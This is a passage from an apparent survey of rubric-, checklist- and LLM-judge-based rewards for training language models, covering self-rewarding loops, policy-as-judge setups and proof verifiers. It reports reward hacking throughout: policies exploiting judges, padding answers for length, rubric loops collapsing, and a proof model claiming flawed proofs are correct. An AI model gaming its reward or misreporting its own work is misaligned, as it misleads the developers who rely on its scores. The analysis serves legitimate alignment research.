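*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from the user's instruction, so it needs no reference answers. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in Spanish, and is rated for importance from 0 to 100.

The simplest way to write a checklist is to show a model the instruction and have it list the requirements, but the result often just repeats the instruction. So the researchers also had four models of different sizes respond to each instruction, then had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, list all the ways a response could fail. When they compared 50 pairs of checklists by hand, they preferred the ones based on responses 56% of the time and the ones based on the instruction alone 38% of the time.

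They used this method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. The larger model then scored pairs of responses on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times per item, and a program averaged the results. Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as counting letters, so the model also wrote a small program for any item it was confident code could check. The final score is the weighted average over all items.

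Separate questions helped the judge in an example where a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. With one question about the language and another about the translation's accuracy, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The checking program gave both 100, so code alone would not have caught the problem.

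The researchers used the scores to choose the better response in each pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization. The share of FollowBench prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and its score on InFoBench, another test of instruction following, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same judge scored responses without checklists, training lowered both results. With checklists written from the instruction alone, the model did just as well on InFoBench but reached only 72.8% on FollowBench.

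Adding criteria can also create new problems. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context.

This use of AI feedback had little to do with safety. On pairs of responses with known labels, the checklist scores were higher for the better response in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs but only 71.4% of safety pairs, on which two conventional reward models exceeded 90%. The researchers note that the method is not a substitute for safety training.

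### Criteria from good and bad answers

A preference label shows which response is better but not why. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and have it write criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a length limit. Others are principles, such as using original expressions.

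A model can always invent a plausible explanation, so the researchers test each rubric by having the model judge the same two responses again with the rubric in view. They discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. *CDRRM* (2026) uses the same test, after having a model describe the strengths and weaknesses of each response. The test removes rubrics that contradict the label, but a rubric can still pass for the wrong reason. For example, a rubric that rewards length can pass when the better response is also the longer one.

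Liu and colleagues then trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to compare responses using those rubrics. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% across a range of judge benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same base model when it was only prompted to write a rubric and judge.

In one test, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The model trained on rubrics listed the limit as a hard rule and chose the response that met it. Two other judges chose a response that broke the limit, one of them after writing that both responses met it.

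Many of the preference labels were AI feedback. For prompts from UltraFeedback, the researchers took the responses GPT-4 had rated highest and lowest, and for science and medicine they used the rankings of two reward models. The criteria therefore partly explain other models' ratings and rankings. In medicine, they still provided a somewhat better reward than ArmoRM, a scalar model. Preference training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8 with the criteria, and to 22.5 when ArmoRM chose the preferred responses.

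### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, report that naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. In JudgeBench, a judge chooses between two responses to a difficult question about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. The result applies only to rubrics written from the prompt alone.

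| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human preferences | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| After splitting and filtering | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Compared with using no rubric, rubrics written without sample responses made both judges much less accurate on both tests. Rubrics written with sample responses raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 11 points but still slightly lowered the other three results. So an ordinary rubric doesn't reliably improve a judge.

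The 42.9% score on JudgeBench is below the 50% expected from guessing, and ties may be the reason. In this setup, a judge checks each criterion separately and a program adds up the results. Two responses that meet the same generic criteria therefore get the same score, which leaves no way to pick the better one.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rubrics written from the question alone raised a model's HealthBench score from 23.9% to 32.0%. The two results may be compatible, because their judge gave one overall score and could still use medical knowledge that wasn't in the rubric. Responses also score well on HealthBench by covering many separate points, which a model can often predict from the question. On JudgeBench, the better response is usually the one with the right answer, and a model that can't answer the question can't write a criterion for that answer.

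### Splitting and filtering

In Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method from Shen and colleagues, a model first writes a rubric after seeing the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the criterion is probably too broad to separate good responses from better ones, so the model splits it into narrower criteria. For example, "Gives sound medical advice" might become separate criteria for stating the urgency, the reason and the warning signs.

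The method then removes criteria that largely repeat others and criteria that favour the responses of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Longer rubrics often count the same quality several times. To see how much this matters, suppose each criterion points towards the better response with average strength $\mu$ and has random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, which falls as the following ratio rises:

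$$\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

Here $w$ contains the weights and $\Sigma$ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. If $m$ criteria are equally strong, have equal weights and have errors with correlation $\rho$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten criteria provide ten times as much information as one if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 times as much if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The method therefore uses the correlations to give overlapping criteria less weight. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%, slightly above the 72.4% it reached with weights chosen by a language model.

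The sample responses made a much larger difference. In the main experiment, half came from GPT-4o and half from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the responses were its own, but was 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini more often gave the right answer, which GPT-4o could turn into a criterion. If so, much of the improvement came from a stronger model's knowledge, much as Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics benefited from reference answers.

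The rubrics also worked as rewards. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on the hardest part of HealthBench, which was not in the training data. Its completeness score rose by 12.5 points and its accuracy score by 5.5. They also report that the reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. The larger rise in reward is weaker evidence, since a reward can rise faster because its criteria are easier to learn.

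### Criteria that nobody needs

Splitting can produce criteria that sound sensible but don't matter. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for the right answer and two for style. If all three count equally, a wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 0.67, while a plain "Canberra" that meets neither scores 0.33.

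Plausible but harmful criteria are hard to spot by reading the rubric. Yang and colleagues had a model add such a criterion to existing rubrics and tested whether two other models could identify the better version. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics themselves, but 91% of the time when it compared responses written to satisfy them.

Their method tests each proposed criterion in two ways. A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. It also writes the best response it can that ignores the criterion, then edits that one to comply. The method keeps the criterion only if the complying version is better both times. For example, a criterion might require checking the options of a multiple-choice question in at least two steps. Deleting those steps from a response leaves an answer with no justification,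 so the criterion passes the first test. But adding a second step to a good one-step explanation doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

### Agreement with experts' rubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues compared rubrics generated by several of these methods with rubrics written by professionals in finance, law, health and other fields. For each task, they ranked responses from eight leading models, once using the expert's rubric and once using a generated one, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

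Rubricon, the researchers' own method, averaged 0.428, compared with 0.393 for Recursive Rubric Decomposition. On HealthBench, Recursive Rubric Decomposition scored 0.365 and the generator from *OpenRubrics* scored 0.119, though the *OpenRubrics* generator is a much smaller model and saw only the prompt. Rubricon drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's, and then looks for gaps in it. The most useful step was to have a model write deliberately bad responses that the rubric might miss and add criteria for their faults.

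Even the best correlation is modest, whereas in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment model-written rubrics trained a policy as well as physicians' rubrics did. This may be because a 7-billion-parameter model makes many obvious mistakes that graders can catch with either kind of rubric, while the answers of eight leading models differ in subtler ways. A rubric that works early in training may stop distinguishing a policy's responses as the policy improves, which is one reason some developers revise rubrics during training.

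Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench prompts. After training with Rubricon's rubrics, it scored 20.5% higher on the physicians' criteria than before training, and 4.5% higher than with rubrics from Recursive Rubric Decomposition. They still recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

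## Models that judge their own training

In most of the experiments so far, one model wrote the responses and another supplied the criteria, the verdicts or both. A developer can also have the policy, or a copy of it, supply these. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 XS rate its own responses in helpful conversations, but the judge stayed the same while the policy changed. If the judge changes too, training can improve both the reward and the responses, or make both worse.

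### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, both to write responses and to judge them. They argued that human preferences may limit a model to roughly human performance, and that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy trains.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept its reasoning and scores only when the scores matched the human ranking.

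In each round that followed, a separate chat model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four responses to each. It gave each response three scores out of 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. For each prompt, a program averaged the scores and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, and the improved model wrote and scored the responses for the next round.

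The loop ran twice, on 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. Three of the researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their votes favoured the later models. However, the average response more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain because evaluators tend to prefer longer answers.

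The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds of the loop. Most of its improvement had come earlier, from judging examples based on data that people had ranked, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

The loop trains on the highest-scoring responses, so the accuracy of those scores matters most. When the final model gave a response full marks, people had ranked that response first only 43.2% of the time. Prompts had fewer than three responses on average, so a response picked at random would have been ranked first roughly 35% of the time.

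The training hardly helped with mathematics, and accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, though their prompts also contained little mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

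### When writer and judge share a mistake

Suppose a model has learned incorrectly that a certain chemical reaction absorbs heat. It writes four answers, three with the mistake and one without. The same error affects its grading, so it gives the three wrong answers 0.8 and the correct one 0.4. GRPO then assigns each wrong answer an advantage of 0.58 and the correct answer −1.73. Training most strongly discourages the only correct answer, and the reward rises as the model gets worse.

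Sampling more verdicts doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake in nearly all of them. A separate judge could make that mistake too, especially if it was trained on similar text, but a model judging its own answers is bound to miss many of the mistakes in them. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that rewards may be less accurate when one model is both policy and judge.

The loop can still work when the model recognises a good answer more reliably than it writes one. If the judge in the example had given the correct answer 0.8 and the others 0.4, the advantages would be 1.73 and −0.58, and the model would learn to write the correct answer more often. That is why Yuan and colleagues' model could improve without new human labels after the start. But the model has nothing to learn from questions where it judges answers no better than it writes them.

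According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the judge in a self-rewarding loop can also stop improving, and the policy then learns to exploit the judge's feedback. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, has the model assess its own judgments in addition to writing and judging responses. The loop then trains the model on its better judgments as well as its better responses. This keeps the judge changing, but the assessments come from the same model and can contain the same mistakes.

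If a model makes the same mistake when answering and when judging, its developer can correct the mistake only with information from outside the training loop, such as fixed checks, human labels, other models or documents. Recent systems differ mainly in which of these sources they use.

### Kimi K2 and its critic

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. The company trained it using fixed checks as the reward for mathematics, logic and programming, and what it calls a self-critique rubric reward for creative writing and open-ended questions.

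K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them using a combination of rubrics. It learned the basics of judging during fine-tuning on a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

Some of the rubrics apply to every prompt and describe the assistant Moonshot wants, one whose answers are clear and relevant, keep a conversation going naturally, and stick to the subject without flattery. Two more rules are meant to prevent reward hacking: a response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The developers can make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the critic weighs the rubrics against its own judgement of quality.

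To keep the critic accurate, the Kimi Team continues to update it during reinforcement learning, using K2's answers to problems that a program can grade. If K2 writes eight solutions to a problem and three are correct, pairing each correct solution with each incorrect one gives 15 pairs in which the better solution is known. The team doesn't specify the exact form of the update, but pairs like these would suit a critic that compares responses. The answers also come from the current policy, so the critic trains on the kinds of answer it will have to judge next.

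The Kimi Team expects this training to carry over to subjective tasks, but this is the weakest part of its argument. Similar training made the larger judge in *J1* more accurate on questions with known answers but barely changed its agreement with human preferences. K2's critic might transfer better because it is a far larger model, but the Kimi Team's description of the method does not report the critic's accuracy on either kind of task.

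In July 2025, K2 was the highest-ranked open model on a public leaderboard where users vote blind, with more than 3,000 votes. This is consistent with the claim, but we can't tell from it how much the critic contributed, because the votes reflect the whole model, including its pretraining and all its other rewards.

The Kimi Team acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward direct, decisive answers. Training the critic on mathematics is unlikely to correct this bias, since a correct solution rarely needs a disclaimer. Someone had to notice it by reading the rubrics or the responses.

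The self-critique reward is meant to improve safety as well as helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and factual accuracy. The developers also used a judge, with a separate rubric for each task, to assess attempts to trick K2 into unsafe answers.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own reward model

DeepSeek limited its use of scalar reward models in R1 because of reward hacking, and it dropped them when it trained DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026). Programs and test cases still provide the reward for tasks they can check. For tasks that are hard to verify, a generative reward model grades the policy's work using rubrics.

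The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek argues that this lets the judge draw on the model's reasoning ability and makes the scores very robust. Improvements in the policy's reasoning are also immediately available to the judge.

Training a model to judge through reinforcement learning requires some way to tell good judgments from bad ones. DeepSeek kept a small, varied set of human annotations, which likely serves this purpose. If V4's training rewards correct verdicts as DeepSeek-GRM's did, the human labels determine which verdicts are correct, and the judge applies what it learns from them to a much larger number of unlabelled responses.

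DeepSeek reports better performance with this minimal set of annotations but gives no figures for the judge. In the closest available comparison, DeepSeek-GRM was only slightly more accurate on average than a scalar model built from the same base. V4 is a much stronger reasoner, so its advantage over a scalar model could be larger. That comparison also used a judge separate from the policy, so it doesn't show the effect of merging the two.

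The judge's rewards affect the final model indirectly. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then combines more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation. The final model generates its own text, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used for the previous version. If a specialist learned to exploit the judge's errors, distillation would transfer that behaviour to the final model. However, the final model can't find new ways to exploit the judge during this stage.

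### What developers disclose

Moonshot published K2's general rubrics, so readers can spot problems like the bias towards confident answers. DeepSeek describes V4's setup in one paragraph and doesn't include the rubrics, the number of human annotations or a comparison with the scalar reward models it replaced.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader use of generative reward models, which now supplement verified rewards for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other finished work. The reward models assess qualities such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and visual appeal, and Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one. K2.5 builds on K2's self-critique, but it is unclear from the description of its reward models whether the policy still does the judging. For visual puzzles,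 the verifier is the older K2.

The Hugging Face model card for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, lists the architecture and benchmark scores but doesn't explain how Moonshot produced the training rewards. K3 may use the same kind of critic as its predecessor, but the card provides no evidence that it does.

American companies' published accounts of judge-based training mostly concern safety and character. OpenAI has described rewarding o1 during training with a judge model that could read its safety policies, and Anthropic has described how Claude uses its constitution to rank responses. Neither account shows how much the company relies on judges to train its models in coding, research or writing, or whether the model being trained ever judges its own work in those areas.

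### Training the judge and the rubric writer together

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, but trained them separately. A sensible rubric can still be useless to the judge model that applies it. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the two models to work together, using a method they call Rubric-ARM.

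Both models start from Qwen3-8B. For each training example, the writer reads the prompt and produces a rubric $r$, and the judge uses it to choose between two responses. If $o$ is the judge's choice and $o^*$ is the response already labelled as better, the shared goal is

$$\max_{\theta_r,\theta_j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(o=o^*)\big]$$

where $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the writer and the judge, and the bracket is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The writer thus earns its reward only through the judge's choices. A rubric is good if it leads the judge to the labelled answer.

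Training the rubric writer and the judge at the same time would be unstable, because each would be learning from the other while the other kept changing. So the researchers freeze the writer and train the judge with GRPO on a fixed set of rubrics, then freeze the judge and train the writer, and repeat. They train the judge first because the writer's early rubrics vary widely, and if the judge is unreliable, a wrong choice could come from either the rubric or the judge. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

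The 74.8% is an average over ten test sets. The same base model reached 58.9% when only prompted to write rubrics and judge, and the separately trained rubric writer and judge from *OpenRubrics* reached 70.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore added 11.2 points over prompting, and training the two together added another 4.7.

In one test, a user mentions the suffering that wars cause and asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict, and the other calls a thumb war a harmless pastime. A competing judge chose the first response and praised its detail. Rubric-ARM's rubric generator made it a hard rule that the response must say whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge correctly chose the second.

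The better judge also trained a better policy. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using the judge to compare each response with one fixed response from the same model, in both orders. A response earned 1 for winning twice, 0.5 for winning once and 0 otherwise. This takes two judgments per response, far fewer than comparing every pair. The policy's average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4. It reached 52.3 when the judge was RM-R1, which reasons without a separate rubric writer.

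Rubric-ARM's judge and rubric writer improve together, but both are separate from the policy and stay fixed while it trains, so their mistakes can differ from the policy's. The labels they learn from are still partly AI feedback, because the *OpenRubrics* data includes comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings. The judge can learn to correct Qwen's mistakes from these labels, but it will also learn GPT-4's mistakes.

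Yu and colleagues take more care over this when training their judge for questions about images. Several leading models apply the rubric to the same sample responses, and the researchers keep the median mark for each criterion. The judge is trained to reproduce these marks before it is used to reward any policy. If one of three models gives full marks to a wrong answer and the other two give none, the median is correctly zero, but it will still be wrong if two of the three make the same mistake.

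### Rubrics that change with the policy

To keep a rubric useful as the policy improves, some developers write new criteria during training, based on what the policy currently produces.

New criteria don't guarantee better answers. Xu and colleagues report results for one such method, OnlineRubrics, also used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test graded by a model, rose from 33.5% to 55.0%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. The policy seems to have learned to write longer answers, and the changing criteria either failed to penalize this or rewarded it.

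Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let the policy write the rubrics for its own training. They observe that a model writing criteria from memory tends to focus on clarity and coherence and miss the facts that matter. In their method, a model first searches over several rounds for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, then turns its findings into separate criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that a judge marks as met.

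The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts with rubrics from different sources. In the self-written version, the latest version of the policy writes new rubrics for each round of training. The policy takes over only the rubric writing. In the table, the score for research tasks is the average of three benchmarks that involve searching for information, and the score for expert questions is the average of three multiple-choice tests.

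| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The benchmarks' own criteria | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The policy's own rubrics worked as well as Gemini's for expert questions but much worse for research tasks, where they added only 1 point after three rounds. Mei and colleagues say the third round performed best overall, but its average across all six benchmarks is 61.2, about level with the 61.6 for Gemini's rubrics.

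The researchers also trained the starting model on only the third round's rubrics and got nearly the same scores as after all three rounds, so having three times as much training doesn't explain the third round's result. The rubrics had changed between rounds. For a prompt about whether artificial turf made with plastic beads can damage the lungs, a first-round criterion only required the response to mention certain emissions. By the second round, a criterion required it to give a specific yearly decline in athletes' lung function.

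The share of rubrics with a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% in the first round to 41.7% in the second. Mei and colleagues call such rubrics verifiable, but they counted them by searching for comparison signs followed by digits. A precise number makes a criterion easier to apply, even if the number is wrong. If the policy misreads a source, its next version learns to repeat the error.

Mei and colleagues ran the loop for five rounds on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to see how long it could continue. The average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. They attribute the collapse to accumulating distortion, in which a policy that has learned to exploit one set of rubrics writes the next set, making it even easier to exploit.

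This experiment is the most direct evidence for the worry about uncorrected errors, even though the system had access to outside information. Searching for documents evidently wasn't enough to correct the errors when the policy chose what to take from them. The experiment doesn't show that Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4 would fail the same way, because their judges also learn from fixed checks or human annotations. A fairer test of those systems would run the same loop with and without those checks or annotations and have people assess the responses after each round.

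The collapse did give a warning. Before it happened, more of the rewards moved to the extremes, either 0 or at least 0.99. If $P_n$ is the share of extreme rewards in round $n$, Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when

$$P_n>\max(0.15,\;2P_{n-1})$$

In the larger model, the share was 0.096 in the first round, 0.054 in the second and 0.195 in the third. The last figure exceeded the third-round limit of 0.15, so the rule would have stopped training one round before the collapse. It gave the same early warning on a 14-billion-parameter model. Developers can apply the rule without human labels, but the researchers derived it from these runs and have not yet shown that it works on others. It would also miss cases where the policy and judge agree on a wrong answer while the rewards stay evenly spread.

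## Judge rewards in reasoning, coding, research and writing

Developers used most of the judges described so far to train models for chat, instruction following or medical advice. They also use judges to train models to write mathematical proofs, programs, research reports and prose. Fixed checks can grade at most part of this work.

### Proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but later in 2025 it trained a model on them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking final answers is not enough, because a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors, and a proof problem may have no number to check. Models trained on final answers still wrote many invalid proofs and, when checking proofs, often accepted ones with obvious flaws.

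The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A generative reward model, which they call the verifier, then learned to list a proof's faults and score it without a reference solution. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

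$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

as long as its output has the required format.

Like other judges trained only on their verdicts, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to do the same by assessing whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this second grade, $R_{\text{meta}}$, so that a correct score supported by invented faults earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

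The verifier then provided the reward for training a model to write proofs. This model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so the researchers made it follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. If the format is right, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of its self-assessment.

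If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for accurately describing what is wrong and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the total reward is 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and at most 0.50 with a claim of perfection. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and a much higher one for finding and fixing the fault before submitting the proof.

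As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training labels. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof received the full mark of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. It can still give a flawed proof full marks if every run misses the same fault.

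Mathematicians graded the finished model's proofs for three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These results are good evidence that the verifier's scores reflect whether a proof is correct.

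The verifier's grading skill helped during the competitions as well as in training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues compare the model with other companies' systems, not with the same model trained only on final answers, so the gain from the verifier's reward alone is unknown. In one comparison, graded by DeepSeek's own verifier, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested, on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league.

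### Scientific questions with a hidden source

A good answer to a technical question reaches the right conclusion, uses terms precisely, notes the limits of a method and connects its claims to evidence. A program that matches final answers checks only the conclusion. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained a model for all of these qualities at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

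The dataset started with about 100,000 documents from the Office of Scientific and Technical Information, part of the US Department of Energy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote questions about passages in the documents and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria for each question. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given only the question, while the judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also had the passage and the rubric. The larger model had to write each rubric only once, but the judge graded 2,048 answers for every update, with 32 answers to each of 64 questions.

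On questions held out of training, the model's average score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The trained model scored close to GPT-OSS-120B, the model that wrote the rubrics. With 8 billion parameters, it is unlikely to know nearly as much science as a model about 15 times its size. It had probably learned, at least in part, how to write answers that satisfy this kind of rubric. The judge from training also graded this test, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't rule out reward hacking specific to that judge.

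They also ran four tests that have known answers and don't come from the training documents.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main, difficult science questions | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, a selection from GPQA Main | 24.2% | 32.3% |

GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing. The trained model may reason better about science, as Bhattarai and colleagues suggest, or it may commit to one of the options more reliably. The two GPQA results overlap because the Diamond questions are also in the main set. The gain on GSM8K is about 12 of 1,319 questions.

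The researchers did only one training run and didn't report the fine-tuned model's results on these tests, so it is unclear whether the rubric reward produced the gains or any training on the documents would have. Still, no judge graded these answers, so the gains can't come from exploiting a judge's preferences.

### Finding the fault in a program

Tests can miss faults in a program, such as a failure on an empty list, because nobody can write a test for every possible input. A judge can read the program and look for problems, but it may be wrong about them.

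Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, let a model find the likely fault and an outside check confirm it. Suppose $R(s,a,c)$ is 1 if output $a$ for task $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 otherwise. An output is correct only if it meets every requirement, so its correctness equals the lowest of these values. A second language model, the critic, tries to find a requirement that the output fails:

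$$\max_{\pi^g}\;\min_{\pi^c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

where $\pi^g$ is the policy that writes the output and $\pi^c$ is the critic.

For code, the policy writes eight programs for each problem, and the critic proposes two test cases for each program. If a test exposes a real fault, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If the program passes, the rewards are reversed. An invalid test also counts against the critic. Both models train on the results with Direct Preference Optimization.

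They compared the method with two forms of reinforcement learning, one using the dataset's own tests and the other a scalar reward model. The table gives average scores on several programming benchmarks for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Existing tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
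| Critic with outside check | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The critic's advantage over the existing tests is less than a point in both cases. On HumanEval, the instruction-tuned version scored 93.3% after training with the critic and 90.9% after training on the existing tests, a difference of about four of the 164 short problems. The critic may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods used different training algorithms.

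Efficiency is the stronger argument for the method, which used 2,000 problems instead of 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. It probably reduced total compute by a smaller proportion, because running a short test usually takes much less compute than having a language model write one.

The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid the faults the critic usually looked for. When they trained both, the share stayed above 39%.

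The researchers also used the method for biographies, where the critic picks out a claim that is probably false and a tool called FactScore checks it against Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of false claims fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while correct ones rose from 22.5 to 24.3. Checking every claim during training left 3.8 false and 25.1 correct, and required 5.7 times as many checks. FactScore provided both the reward and the final measurement, but the test used 50 people who weren't in the training data.

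The outside check is essential. When the researchers replaced FactScore's verdicts with random ones in a run with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the model made more false claims after training than before.

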